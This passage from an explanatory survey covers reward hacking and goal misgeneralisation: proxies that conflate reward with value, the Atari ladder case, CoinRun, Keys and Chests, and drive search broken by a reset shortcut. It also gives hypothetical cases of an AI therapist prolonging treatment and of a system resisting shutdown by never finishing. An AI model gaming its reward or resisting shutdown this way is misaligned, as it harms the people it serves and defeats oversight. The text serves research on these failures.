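The paper's main example has three states: a common state with a reward of 0, a means with a reward of −1, and an end with a large reward, M. The agent can try to move on or stay where it is. In the common state, an attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability ε, so the agent takes 1/ε steps on average to reach the means. From there it can move straight to the end, which sends it back to the common state. The best policy is always to move on. The worst is to go to the means and stay there, receiving −1 on every step forever.

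Suppose M is 20 and the proxy is correct except that it gives a reward of 1 for the means instead of −1. One full round then earns 21 under the proxy and 19 under the true reward. A round takes the waiting time plus two steps, one at the means and one at the end.

| | Average wait of 15 steps | Average wait of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a round | 17 steps | 102 steps |
| Proxy reward per step for moving on | 21/17, about 1.24 | 21/102, about 0.21 |
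| Proxy reward per step for staying at the means | 1 | 1 |
| What the agent does | Moves on | Stays at the means |
| True reward per step | 19/17, about 1.12 | −1 |

With the shorter wait, the proxy is wrong about the means, but the agent still behaves perfectly. With the longer wait, the agent earns nearly five times as much proxy reward by staying at the means, and its true average is −1 instead of the achievable 0.19. The proxy and the agent's competence are the same in both environments. The agent switches policies at an average wait of 19 steps, where both policies earn the same proxy reward.

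The reward needed to trap the agent at the means shrinks as the end becomes harder to reach. With M at 20 and an average wait of w steps, staying at the means scores higher if the proxy's reward for it exceeds 20/(w + 1). That threshold is 1.25 for a wait of 15 steps, about 0.2 for 100 and about 0.02 for 1,000. With a 1,000-step wait, an error that rewards the means only slightly more than 0.02 is enough to trap the agent, even though the end is worth about a thousand times as much.

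### From slight conflation to the worst outcome

Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this result for the three-state environment. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, if M is large enough and the wait is long enough, every policy that maximises a proxy with at least that degree of conflation has a true average of −1. For a minimum degree of 0.1, an M above 900 and an average wait above 30 steps are sufficient. The same outcome can occur well below these thresholds, as it does in the table, where the degree of conflation is about 0.1 in both columns.

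A larger prize makes the agent less likely to go for it. A conflated proxy includes a share of value, and the value of the means rises with M because the means leads to the end. The agent can collect that share at every step, but the prize only once per round. If the reward for the means stayed at 1, a larger prize would help, and an M above 101 would get the agent to go for the prize even with the 100-step wait.

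Two further theorems concern where conflation comes from. Developers often have a program learn the reward from human choices. People compare two short stretches of behaviour, and the program looks for a reward function under which the stretches they chose earned more. The standard method assumes that the probability of choosing stretch h over stretch h′ depends only on the rewards within them:

P(h over h′) = σ(total reward in h − total reward in h′)

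Here σ is a function that turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. But people also care about where a stretch ends up. Someone choosing between two cars, for example, thinks about how well each will age. Marklund and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which the person adds the value of the final state to the rewards collected on the way.

They prove that if people choose in this way and the program assumes that they don't, the program can learn value (V) instead of reward. This happens when the data are unlimited, each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states together. The learned reward then equals V plus a constant, which is complete conflation.

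By the last theorem, an agent that maximises this learned reward in the three-state environment ends up at −1 for any average wait longer than one step, provided M is above a modest threshold (about 1.08 for a wait of 15 steps). If M is 20 and the common state counts as 0, the learned reward is about 16.8 per step for staying at the means and 2.1 for moving on. The environment that was safe with a slightly wrong proxy is therefore unsafe with this one. Longer stretches of behaviour would give the program a mixture of reward and value instead of pure value, which would reduce the error but not remove it.

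### What makes an environment sensitive

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties behind these results. The agent can't visit some high-reward states often, and some high-value states that it can visit often have a reward well below average. In the example, removing either property removes the trap. With an average wait of one step, a round would take three steps and earn 7 per step under the proxy, so the agent would move on. If the agent had to leave the means after one step, it could not collect the reward there repeatedly.

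The paper's imagined AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder has both properties. Treatment often involves exposing patients to a thought that triggers a compulsion and asking them to resist it, at first for perhaps a minute and later for longer. A reward function learned from therapists' choices might reward each short success, and those rewards would stop once the patient was cured and left. The system could then get more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely than by curing the patient.

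By the same reasoning, a system could resist shutdown in an unusual way. If the human's goal is for the system to shut down and the proxy rewards steps toward that goal, the system could keep taking those steps and never finish. AI safety researchers usually worry instead that a system will avoid shutdown because it needs to keep running to achieve some other goal.

These examples are hypothetical. The researchers' first theorem covers only the three-state environment, and they leave more complex environments to future work. They also expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real systems, because a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. They prove that slight conflation can be disastrous but do not estimate how often it is.

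### The agent on the ladder

The best-known practical case is *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, in which Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games without giving them the score. An annotator compared pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and a neural network learned to predict rewards from these choices. The agents also learned from recordings of human play.

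In one of the games, Montezuma's Revenge, the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The agent received learned reward for being close to the key, and it could keep collecting that reward indefinitely. Getting the key would have completed the level and ended the game. In another game, Private Eye, an agent moved back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding, collecting learned reward without catching him.

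The ladder has both properties that make an environment sensitive, but it is weaker evidence about why the reward was wrong. In most of the experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, the annotator was a program that compared clips by the game's true score. The program didn't look ahead, so human foresight could not have caused conflation in those runs. A network might also learn to reward the ladder because it appears in the same clips as the key. Lasting failures of this kind arose when the researchers froze a learned reward and trained new agents on it without adding comparisons, which suggests that continuing feedback can correct a proxy before the agent exploits it for long.

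Designers have made the same mistake by hand. Marklund and colleagues recall a boat-racing agent that earned reward for hitting targets and learned to circle through the same ones without finishing a lap. An agent learning to ride a bicycle earned reward for getting closer to its destination, and it circled the destination at varying distances. A method from 1999 avoids such loops by rewarding progress and subtracting the same amount when the agent loses it. An agent that goes in circles then gains nothing overall, and one that stands still on a ladder earns nothing extra.

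### When a proxy leaves something out

A proxy can also be wrong because it omits something that matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a human who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose proxy includes only some of them. More of each attribute is better, but resources are limited, so the robot must eventually trade one against another. In their example, the designers of an online content recommender care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy includes only the first two. Optimising it helps at first and then does harm, as the system takes resources from diversity and well-being.

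If the robot settles in a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score. This need not be bad overall, so the paper's main theorem adds a condition. Roughly, for any level of utility, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible to achieve or worse than that level. Under this condition, optimising the proxy will eventually push true utility to or below any given level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

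The proviso matters a great deal, as a small example from Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, makes clear. Suppose that only happiness (x) and beauty (y) matter, that true utility is x + y, and that resources limit the two to

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

with neither below 0. The best state has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. A proxy that counts only happiness pushes happiness to 4.25 and beauty to 0. If both started at 3, total utility falls from 6 to 4.25. If both started at 2, it *rises* from 4 to 4.25, so optimising the bad proxy is better than doing nothing. But if beauty could fall to −10, the same proxy would end with a total of about −5.7. The robot would have given up ten more units of beauty for an extra 0.07 of happiness.

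Neth argues that the theorem's condition is too weak because it does not guarantee any loss from the starting point, as the example with both attributes at 2 shows. Neth also argues that it is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. A proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get, as in the three-state environment, where nothing is worse than −1.

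Neth proposes two conditions instead. Under Minimal Balance, every best achievable state has at least one attribute that the proxy omits above its minimum. Fully optimising the proxy then misses the best outcome, but may still improve on the present. Under Actual Balance, some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and every achievable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. Optimising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. For example, an academic department that rewards only the number of publications might gain from having more papers that are slightly less significant, but no number of papers would make up for a complete lack of significance.

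Actual Balance is the more useful test because it is based on a loss that people would notice and does not require them to put exact numbers on utility. Like the theorem it replaces, it describes only where optimisation ends up, not how long the proxy helps before it starts to do harm.

### When optimising a proxy is safe

Optimising a proxy to the limit is safe if the proxy and the true goal are highest in the same state. It can also leave people better off if the omitted attributes have little room to fall, as when happiness and beauty both started at 2. In the three-state environment, the proxy is safe if the reward it gives for the means is below the threshold.

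Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe ways to make a proxy safe when none of this holds. If the robot keeps every omitted attribute unchanged, and the proxy correctly ranks changes in the rest, a gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. Alternatively, the human can revise the proxy regularly so that it always includes the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require. This works if the robot moves in small steps between revisions and does not waste resources. Combining the two approaches, with a suitable choice of attributes at each step, leads to the best achievable state.

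Neth points out that people use proxies because they can't measure everything they care about. To choose the right attributes for each revision, they would need the very measurements they lack. Neth suggests a less demanding rule of stopping optimisation when things get worse, which requires people to know only whether true utility is rising or falling. Even that can be hard to tell if the harm is delayed or has several possible causes, and the rule fails if an AI system resists being switched off.

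Limiting how hard the agent optimises is another option. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies rewards that score outcomes and ignore how the agent brought them about. It proves that, under certain conditions, a highly capable agent needs an enormous amount of information about human preferences to be safe. The reward must identify safe outcomes for a vast range of circumstances, because any one safe outcome may turn out to be unattainable. If any particular outcome is attainable with probability at most p, the information required grows in proportion to 1/p.

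The main theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about similar ones. This makes the task much harder than it is for a system that can generalise. The researchers also prove a version in which the agent generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and they argue that the requirement would often still be enormous. That argument relies on further simplifying assumptions, so the result is better evidence that an obstacle may exist than of how large it would be.

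The same paper has a more encouraging result, called Goldilocks' Law. Even a proxy with very little information about human preferences can improve on uninformed behaviour if the agent optimises it only gently. The agent does this by staying close to a default way of acting, and some of the available defaults must be better than others. Developers already apply a similar limit when they penalise a language model during training for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. However, a limited agent may also miss the most valuable things it could have done.

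### How bad is the worst outcome?

An average of −1 is the worst possible result in the three-state environment, but we can't tell from the example whether it is a nuisance or a disaster. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that neither the best nor the worst possible outcome is a good standard for comparison. An agent can fall far short of the best outcome and still be useful. The worst outcome is what a malicious agent would aim for, whereas most worries about misaligned AI are about harm it would cause while pursuing some other aim.

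They use two other reference points. The baseline value is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is what a very simple course of events, unrelated to human preferences, would be worth. In the building game Minecraft, the baseline might be a city that players keep improving, and the orthogonal case a world of random blocks or empty air. A result V is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

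V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

In one example, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that achieves 3.9 has destroyed half of the value between them, so its performance is catastrophic to degree 0.5. A robot that knocks over a vase also falls below the baseline, but only by a tiny fraction of the distance to the orthogonal value. On this scale, the agent on the ladder did negligible damage, although it failed completely at its game.

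### Learning what people expect

One remedy for conflation is to assume that people choose with later rewards in mind. The learning program would then treat a choice as evidence about both reward and expected value, and try to separate them. In the three-state environment, for example, with the 100-step wait and the common state set to 0, the value of the means is about 18.6 and the value of the end is about 19.8. Someone can therefore strongly prefer the means to the common state even though the means has a negative reward.

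A program with an accurate model of the environment can recover each state's reward by subtracting the expected value of the next state from the value of the current one. For the means this gives 18.6 − 19.8, or about −1.2, so the program correctly identifies the means as unpleasant. The end comes out at about 19.8 and the common state at about −0.2. Each figure is lower than the true reward by the long-run average reward of about 0.2, which doesn't affect what the agent does because it is the same for every state.

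This calculation depends on knowing what people expected to happen next. If they thought the wait was much shorter than it is, or had a different plan in mind, the program would subtract the wrong value and treat part of their mistake as a preference. Marklund and colleagues think future systems may separate ends from means better than current methods do, but perfect separation may be too difficult. The three-state example suggests that even a small remaining error could matter, since with a wait of 1,000 steps, a reward of just over 0.02 for the means is too much.

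### Treating a stated reward as evidence

The other remedy concerns rewards that designers write themselves. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat its reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the environment the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, Alice writes a reward for a robot that must reach a target, preferring dirt paths to grass. She never considers lava, and there is none where she tests the robot. If the robot later encounters lava and takes her reward literally, it may drive through it, because the reward includes no penalty for lava.

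The proposed method starts from a set of possible true rewards. It assumes that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if the proxy leads to behaviour that is good by the true reward *in the training environment*. In symbols,

P(proxy | true reward, training environment) ∝ exp(b × expected true reward of the resulting behaviour there)

where b reflects how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, to work out which true rewards are plausible. A true reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour where there is no lava, so Alice's proxy is equally good evidence for both. The robot remains uncertain about lava, and a cautious planner goes around it.

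Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in simulated grid worlds, where it did substantially better than taking the reward literally. It also helped when two sensors that had always agreed in training began to disagree. The robot went to a target that both sensors detected instead of relying only on the sensor used in its stated reward.

The method could also help the agent in the three-state environment. Suppose the designer had the 15-step wait in mind and set a reward of 1 for the means. A reward of −1 would have led to the same behaviour there, so an agent that knows this should treat both as possible true rewards. In the environment with the 100-step wait, staying at the means would then earn 1 or −1 per step, while moving on would earn about 0.21 or 0.19, so an agent that guards against the worse possibility would move on.

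But the robot has to know which environment the designer had in mind, and its set of possible rewards has to include the true one. If it wrongly believed that the designer had planned for the 100-step wait, it would take the reward of 1 as evidence that the designer wanted it to stay at the means. Exact calculation is also impractical for large problems, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use approximations. A cautious robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid new options that are better than the old ones.

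Both remedies aim to give an agent a more accurate reward to pursue, so they would not by themselves have helped the key-collecting agent.

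## What training can and cannot test

The key-collecting agent earned reward only for opening chests, so its reward was correct. But in its training mazes, an agent that pursued keys would have scored about as well as one that pursued open chests. Training selects by score, so it cannot favour one goal over another when both lead to the same score.

### Two goals that fit the same choices

Shah and colleagues give a simple example without a neural network. An assistant that books flights for Alice searches for weights on cost, stops and night travel that would explain the flights she chose in the past. In Alice's own scoring, a flight loses 1 point per unit of cost, 5 per stop and 3 for flying at night. The assistant happens to find weights that also subtract 5 per stop but *add* 1 per unit of cost and 2 for flying at night.

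The table scores the flights in two past choices from the paper, then in a new choice that I have made up.

| Choice | Flight | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past | Cost 7, direct, night (Alice's choice) | −10 | 9 |
| Past | Cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Past | Cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| Past | Cost 8, direct, night (Alice's choice) | −11 | 10 |
| Past | Cost 5, one stop, night | −13 | 2 |
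| Past | Cost 7, one stop, day | −12 | 2 |
| New | Cost 4, direct, day | −4 | 4 |
| New | Cost 9, direct, night | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights fit Alice's past choices perfectly, because each time she took the only direct flight. When two direct flights are available, the assistant books the one she likes less. A thousand more copies of the same two choices would not have exposed the error, but one past choice between a cheap direct flight and an expensive one at the same time of day would have ruled out the assistant's weights.

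Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are best for both in every condition available for training. Suppose that pursuing the second goal would do very badly by the first in some other condition. If a training method could produce any agent that is optimal in training, it may produce one that pursues the second goal in new conditions. Training scores cannot reveal this problem, because the agent behaves optimally during training.

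The proof shows that the wrong agent is possible, but not how likely it is. It also assumes that training does not favour any agent over another that behaves equally well, but real training methods find some solutions more easily than others.

### What decides between them

A learner's tendencies to favour some solutions over others are called inductive biases, and they come from the design of the network and the training algorithm. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation has two preconditions. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn general skills, and there must be a proxy that correlates with the goal during training but not afterwards. Both conditions are common, so goal misgeneralisation depends mostly on whether the learner's biases favour the proxy.

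They expect proxies to be easier to learn for two reasons. A proxy may depend on simpler features, as "go right" is simpler than "find the coin". It may also be denser, giving the agent more frequent signs of progress. The agent picks up keys at least as often as it opens chests, which may be one reason it learned to pursue keys. A built-in liking for opening boxes similarly helped the simulated foragers by giving them something to pursue long before their first meal.

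Sometimes neither candidate is obviously simpler. Langosco and his co-authors trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape had always appeared together in training, so the agent would have earned the same reward by pursuing either one.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of this maze to find out why. They concluded that the agents had learned to detect the goal through a particular colour channel of the image, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. Retraining with a different random seed, which changes only the random elements of the run, could change what the agent preferred. A developer who tests one agent may therefore learn little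 about the next one trained the same way.

A single agent can even contain two different proxies. In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always against a wall at the right-hand end. The training method used an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which guides the actor's learning by estimating how much reward each situation will lead to. Langosco and colleagues found that the trained critic gave high estimates at the end of the level whether or not a coin was there.

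They then made the end wall passable, and the agent carried on through it in all 114 runs that reached it. If the actor had learned to seek what the critic valued, the agent would have stopped at the wall or gone back to it. The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right, but neither had learned to pursue the coin.

### How researchers define the failure

To call these failures goal misgeneralisation, researchers need a way to tell pursuit of a wrong goal from mere incompetence. Langosco and colleagues do this by asking whether an agent's path is better explained by a goal or by a fixed rule for reacting to what the agent sees. They call such a rule a device. For a path τ, they calculate

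p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d), summed over possible devices d

where η is the weight given to each goal or device in advance. An agent's goal has misgeneralised if it earns low reward in the new conditions and, on average, p_agent is greater than p_device.

The researchers checked this with rule-generated paths on a 20-by-20 grid. When a path led straight to the goal's old location, they calculated a probability above 99.9% that it came from a goal-directed agent. The probability was about 7% when a path wandered at random unless it met the old route. The definition therefore separates the two failures on a small grid, but in a large environment the calculation quickly becomes impossible, and it is hard to say which goals to include.

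Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation in a way that covers any learning system. A system is *capable* of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in new conditions, the system is capable of the intended task, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

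The definitions differ on what the agent must be able to do. Suppose an agent goes to the coin's old position because it cannot recognise a coin anywhere else, and brief retraining does not fix this. Langosco and his co-authors would count this as goal misgeneralisation, since the agent competently reaches the wrong place. Shah and his co-authors would call it a failure of capability. In practice, researchers mostly watch what the agent does and ask whether some simple goal would explain it.

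### Failures that researchers built

Matthew Barnett proposed the environment with keys and chests in 2019 as an analogy to the human craving for calories, with keys in place of calories. He expected that an agent trained where keys were scarce would spend all its time collecting them once they became abundant, and would earn no reward.

When Langosco and colleagues later reversed the ratio of keys to chests, their agent failed only partly, because it still opened some chests while it collected keys. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

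In Monster Gridworld, by Shah and colleagues, the only change is that the episode lasts longer. The grid starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 each time a monster catches it. Shields are worth no points, but when a monster catches an agent that has a shield, both the monster and the shield are destroyed. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain, then apples once the monsters are gone.

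One set of agents trained on 25-step episodes in which monsters were almost always present. When run for 200 steps, these agents often destroyed every monster but kept collecting shields, and they ate fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Their behaviour lay between pursuing the intended goal and having a fixed preference for shields. Training had rewarded them for apples and never for shields, but it had given them little practice in situations where shields were useless.

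In Tree Gridworld the agent causes the change itself. It earns 1 point for each tree it chops, and new trees grow faster when more are standing. With n trees left out of a maximum of ten, the chance that a new tree appears on any step is

0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11)

but never less than one in a million. That gives about 22% with five trees, 9% with one and almost nothing with none. The best policy is to leave enough trees standing to keep the supply up.

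The agent in this world keeps learning for as long as it acts, so there is no separate test. At first it chops so badly that the grid is nearly always full of trees, and chopping faster always brings more reward. Once it is good enough to clear the whole forest, its reward falls to almost zero for a long time. Eventually it learns to leave the last few trees alone, and later to chop freely only when at least seven are standing. When the researchers set the minimum growth rate to zero, the forest never grew back and the agent could not recover.

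Until the agent became skilled, "chop as fast as you can" and "chop sustainably" led to much the same behaviour. Similarly, a forager who never finds much sugar doesn't need a rule about when to stop. Continued training corrected the mistake, but only after the damage was done, and only because the damage was reversible.

Shah and his co-authors designed these worlds to produce failures. In early versions of Monster Gridworld, agents ran away from the monsters instead of collecting shields, so the researchers made the monsters faster. They acknowledge that such examples provide little evidence of how often goals misgeneralise in practice.

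One of their cases arose without being designed. Another team had trained an agent in a 3D world to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each time. A partner bot often showed it the right order, and the agent learned to follow. When the partner was replaced by a bot that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed it too and did far worse than if it had moved at random. The agent could observe that it was losing points, but in training it had never needed to question its partner. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports a similar failure in agents that use software tools. These agents learned to run a web search in response to a cue that had accompanied factual questions, and they did so even when the cue came with a maths problem.

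The agents in these mazes and grids began training with no knowledge, so the reward was their only evidence about their goal. A system that already knows a lot about people might learn the intended goal more easily, but it might also find proxies that do not exist in a maze.

### Early goals persist

Most of these experiments involve a single round of training, but developers often train a system for one purpose and then for another. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens to the earlier goal. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object, such as a red cross or a blue diamond. The 12 possible objects combined three colours and four shapes. Twelve agents trained on only one object, and another 96 trained on one object and then a second, with three million steps per object.

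The researchers then put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They did this for 276 pairs, with 100 episodes per pair, and included a colour and two shapes that no agent had trained on. In the main set of training runs, each maze contained only one object, so the agents had never had to choose.

Even so, the agents' choices were orderly. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent using three quarters of the pairs, then used the scores to predict the agent's choices in the rest. Excluding near ties, about 90% of the predictions were right. The agents had acquired something like a ranking of objects that their training had never required them to rank.

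Shape generally influenced the rankings more than colour did, but the agent that chose the yellow gem had gone by colour. This is another reason not to expect one simple rule about which proxies networks prefer. Crosses had the most influence and black had the least, perhaps because the maze walls were black too.

Agents kept their preferences from the first stage of training after the second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on red crosses. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and the new feature less, than it otherwise would have. For example, an agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses cared more about red and much less about crosses than one trained only on red crosses.

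Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model that tracks a few numbers instead of the network's 4.8 million. The value of an object is φ · Sw, where φ lists the object's features, w holds the numbers that change in training, and S reflects how readily the network learns each feature. Training on an object raises its value to a fixed level, 1/τ, by changing w as follows:

new w = w + [(1/τ − φ · Sw) / |Sᵀφ|²] × Sᵀφ

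In a simplified case, the network learns every feature equally easily, all features start at 0, and training continues until the current goal is worth 2. Training therefore splits any shortfall equally between the goal's colour and its shape.

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
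| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the third row, red is already worth 1 when the second stage begins, so a red cross needs only 1 more point, and half of that goes to red. The finished agent values a red cross at 2 and a red diamond at 2.5. It would do perfectly well in the second stage, where there are only red crosses, but given a choice it would go for its old goal. The second stage cannot remove the old preference because it doesn't hurt the agent's performance there.

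In the full model, some features can be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. Brown and Young fitted it to 298 agents, including 190 that had trained with irrelevant objects in some of their mazes. Again leaving out near ties, it predicted the preferred object in 88% of pairs, compared with 77% for a version that used only the last stage of training. A version that used both stages but took no account of their order predicted 87%, so order matters less overall than it might appear from the table. In the experiments, order made a clear difference only when the two goals shared a feature.

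The study used one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze. It also trained each agent only once, which is a limitation because Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that much could depend on the random seed. The same patterns appeared across many pairs of goals, which partly makes up for this. It is unknown whether the patterns would hold for goals, such as being helpful, that are not made up of separate features.

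### Drives found by search

In the experiments so far, the reward stayed fixed and the agent learned a proxy for it. Evolution also shaped the reward itself by building in drives such as hunger. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, reproduced this process with modern learning agents, much as Singh and colleagues did with their simulated foragers.

Metoyer searched combinations of four drives, which were to see a new view, pick something up, put something down, and open or close a door or open a box. Each drive is a need h between 0 and 1 that starts every episode at 0.5. It grows by a refill rate g on each step and falls by an amount s when the matching event happens. The agent earns drive reward whenever its total need falls:

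drive reward = Σ w × (h before)² − Σ w × (h after)²

The search chose w, s and g for each drive, and scored each set of drives by how well new agents learned two tasks with it. The agents also received the ordinary reward for completing the task. The score was an agent's average success rate over all of its training, so it reflected speed of learning as well as final skill. One search method sampled mostly near earlier successes, and another sampled at random. Each tried 120 sets of drives, and together they took 1,560 training runs.

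Metoyer then gave the best set from each method to new agents, 20 per task, and added a third task not used in the search. All three tasks involve finding objects and opening doors. For comparison, other agents received only the task reward, a bonus for novelty, or a set of drives Metoyer had designed by hand in an earlier study.

| Reward | Search task 1 | Search task 2 | Unseen task |
|---|---|---|---|
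| Task reward only | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
| Best drives from random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
| Best drives from guided search | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 |
| Hand-designed drives | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 |

The drives from the guided search helped a great deal on the unseen task, although only 4 of the 20 agents fully solved it. All 20 agents with hand-designed drives solved it, but two of those three drives had an advantage on that task, because one responded only to picking up the key and the other only to opening the locked door. Metoyer suggests, though nobody has tested this, that the searched drives did worse because they reward opening a door only once per episode. The unseen task has several doors, so an agent may use up that reward before it reaches the door that matters.

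The last experiment added an action that sets all four needs to zero without a penalty. With the drives from the guided search, this action gives a reward of about 0.64 on the first step, the most the drives can give in a whole episode. Before, an agent had to explore, handle objects and open doors to collect that reward, which led it towards the solution. With the reset action, it could get the reward without doing any of this.

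On the first search task, the learning score fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of agents that solved the task fell from 20 out of 20 to 4. Metoyer had publicly registered a prediction that performance would collapse before running the test. The score of 0.136 was also lower than the 0.286 for agents with no drives, though those agents came from a separate set of runs.

Late in training, the agents used the reset action on 8% of steps, less than the 14% expected from choosing at random among seven actions, so they were not pressing it obsessively. They also gained little from it, collecting 0.637 of drive reward per episode compared with 0.592 without it. But they lost the guidance that the drives had provided, and their behaviour stayed much closer to random.

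This is closer to sugar than the key-collecting agent is in one respect, because the search selected drives by how well agents did over a whole course of learning, as natural selection selects tastes by how well animals do over their lives. The new agents then learned from scratch with the reset action available, like people who grow up surrounded by sweeteners. Learning did not correct the problem, because the drives were part of what the agents learned from.

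The collapse was seen with only one set of drives, on one task, with a reset that carried no penalty, so it does not show how vulnerable drives found by search are in general. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits in the search. The search could then reject drives that a reset can satisfy, but this would not protect against exploits nobody foresaw.

### More varied training

The most obvious remedy is to train in conditions where the goal and the proxy lead to different scores. This works in several of these worlds. In Monster Gridworld, agents trained on 100-step episodes met situations without monsters and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with the coin anywhere in the last fifth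 of each level, and their agent learned to find coins everywhere.

Training has to vary the right things. The original CoinRun agent had already trained on 100,000 levels with different obstacles and enemies. That taught it to get through unfamiliar levels, but not what to look for in them, because the coin was always at the end. The amount of variety needed also differs between environments. In a maze where the cheese always appeared in an area near the top right corner, agents kept using its location as a guide until that area was quite large.

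Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few training levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy may not be enough to rule out an agent that pursues the proxy. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the goal and the proxy call for different behavior in a share α of the training levels. An agent that always pursues the proxy scores, on average, at most α below the best possible score. If training stops within ε of the best possible score, and α is no larger than ε, the score cannot rule that agent out. With α at 0.01, for example, an agent that ignores the goal completely may still score 99% of the maximum.

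The researchers tested this in three small mazes. In one, the cheese was usually in a corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. The third was a version of Keys and Chests. Agents trained in the ordinary way, on a fixed mixture of levels, pursued the proxy in the corner and chest mazes unless at least about 10% of the levels were revealing. In the dish maze, 1% was enough to prevent this.

Their remedy is to choose training levels by the agent's regret, which is the gap between the best possible score on a level and the score the agent gets. In symbols, for a policy π on level θ,

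regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

where V is the expected reward. An agent that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there, and a regret of up to 1 when it is elsewhere. If only one level in a thousand has the cheese elsewhere, this hardly affects the average score. But a program that looks for levels with high regret will pick those levels again and again, until the agent can no longer do well by ignoring the cheese.

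The ideal version of this method finds the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. Abdel Sadek and his co-authors prove that any policy within ε of that ideal is also within ε of the best possible score under every mixture of the available levels. Goal misgeneralisation is therefore impossible on those levels.

Practical versions came close in some cases. One method stores levels with high regret and trains on them again, and a more advanced one also edits them to make similar levels. In the corner maze, every regret-based method worked when 1% of levels were revealing. The most advanced method worked in all three mazes at every nonzero share of revealing levels the researchers tried, down to one in 100,000. But it had an unrealistic advantage because a separate program solved each maze and supplied the best possible score.

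Without that program, the method has to estimate the best possible score from the highest the agent has achieved on the level, so the fix for one proxy depends on another, which can also fail. This estimate worked badly in Keys and Chests. On levels with few chests, the agent seldom did well even by chance, so its best score was low and its regret looked small. The advanced method then did worse than ordinary training on a fixed mixture. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that exact regret cannot be computed in complex environments because that requires knowing the best policy, so practical methods use stand-ins.

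Training cannot use regret to select a level that the program has no way to produce. When the training mixture contained no revealing levels, the editing method succeeded only if its edits could create some. The method also needs a correct reward on those levels, and designers are most likely to get rewards wrong in situations they seldom think about.

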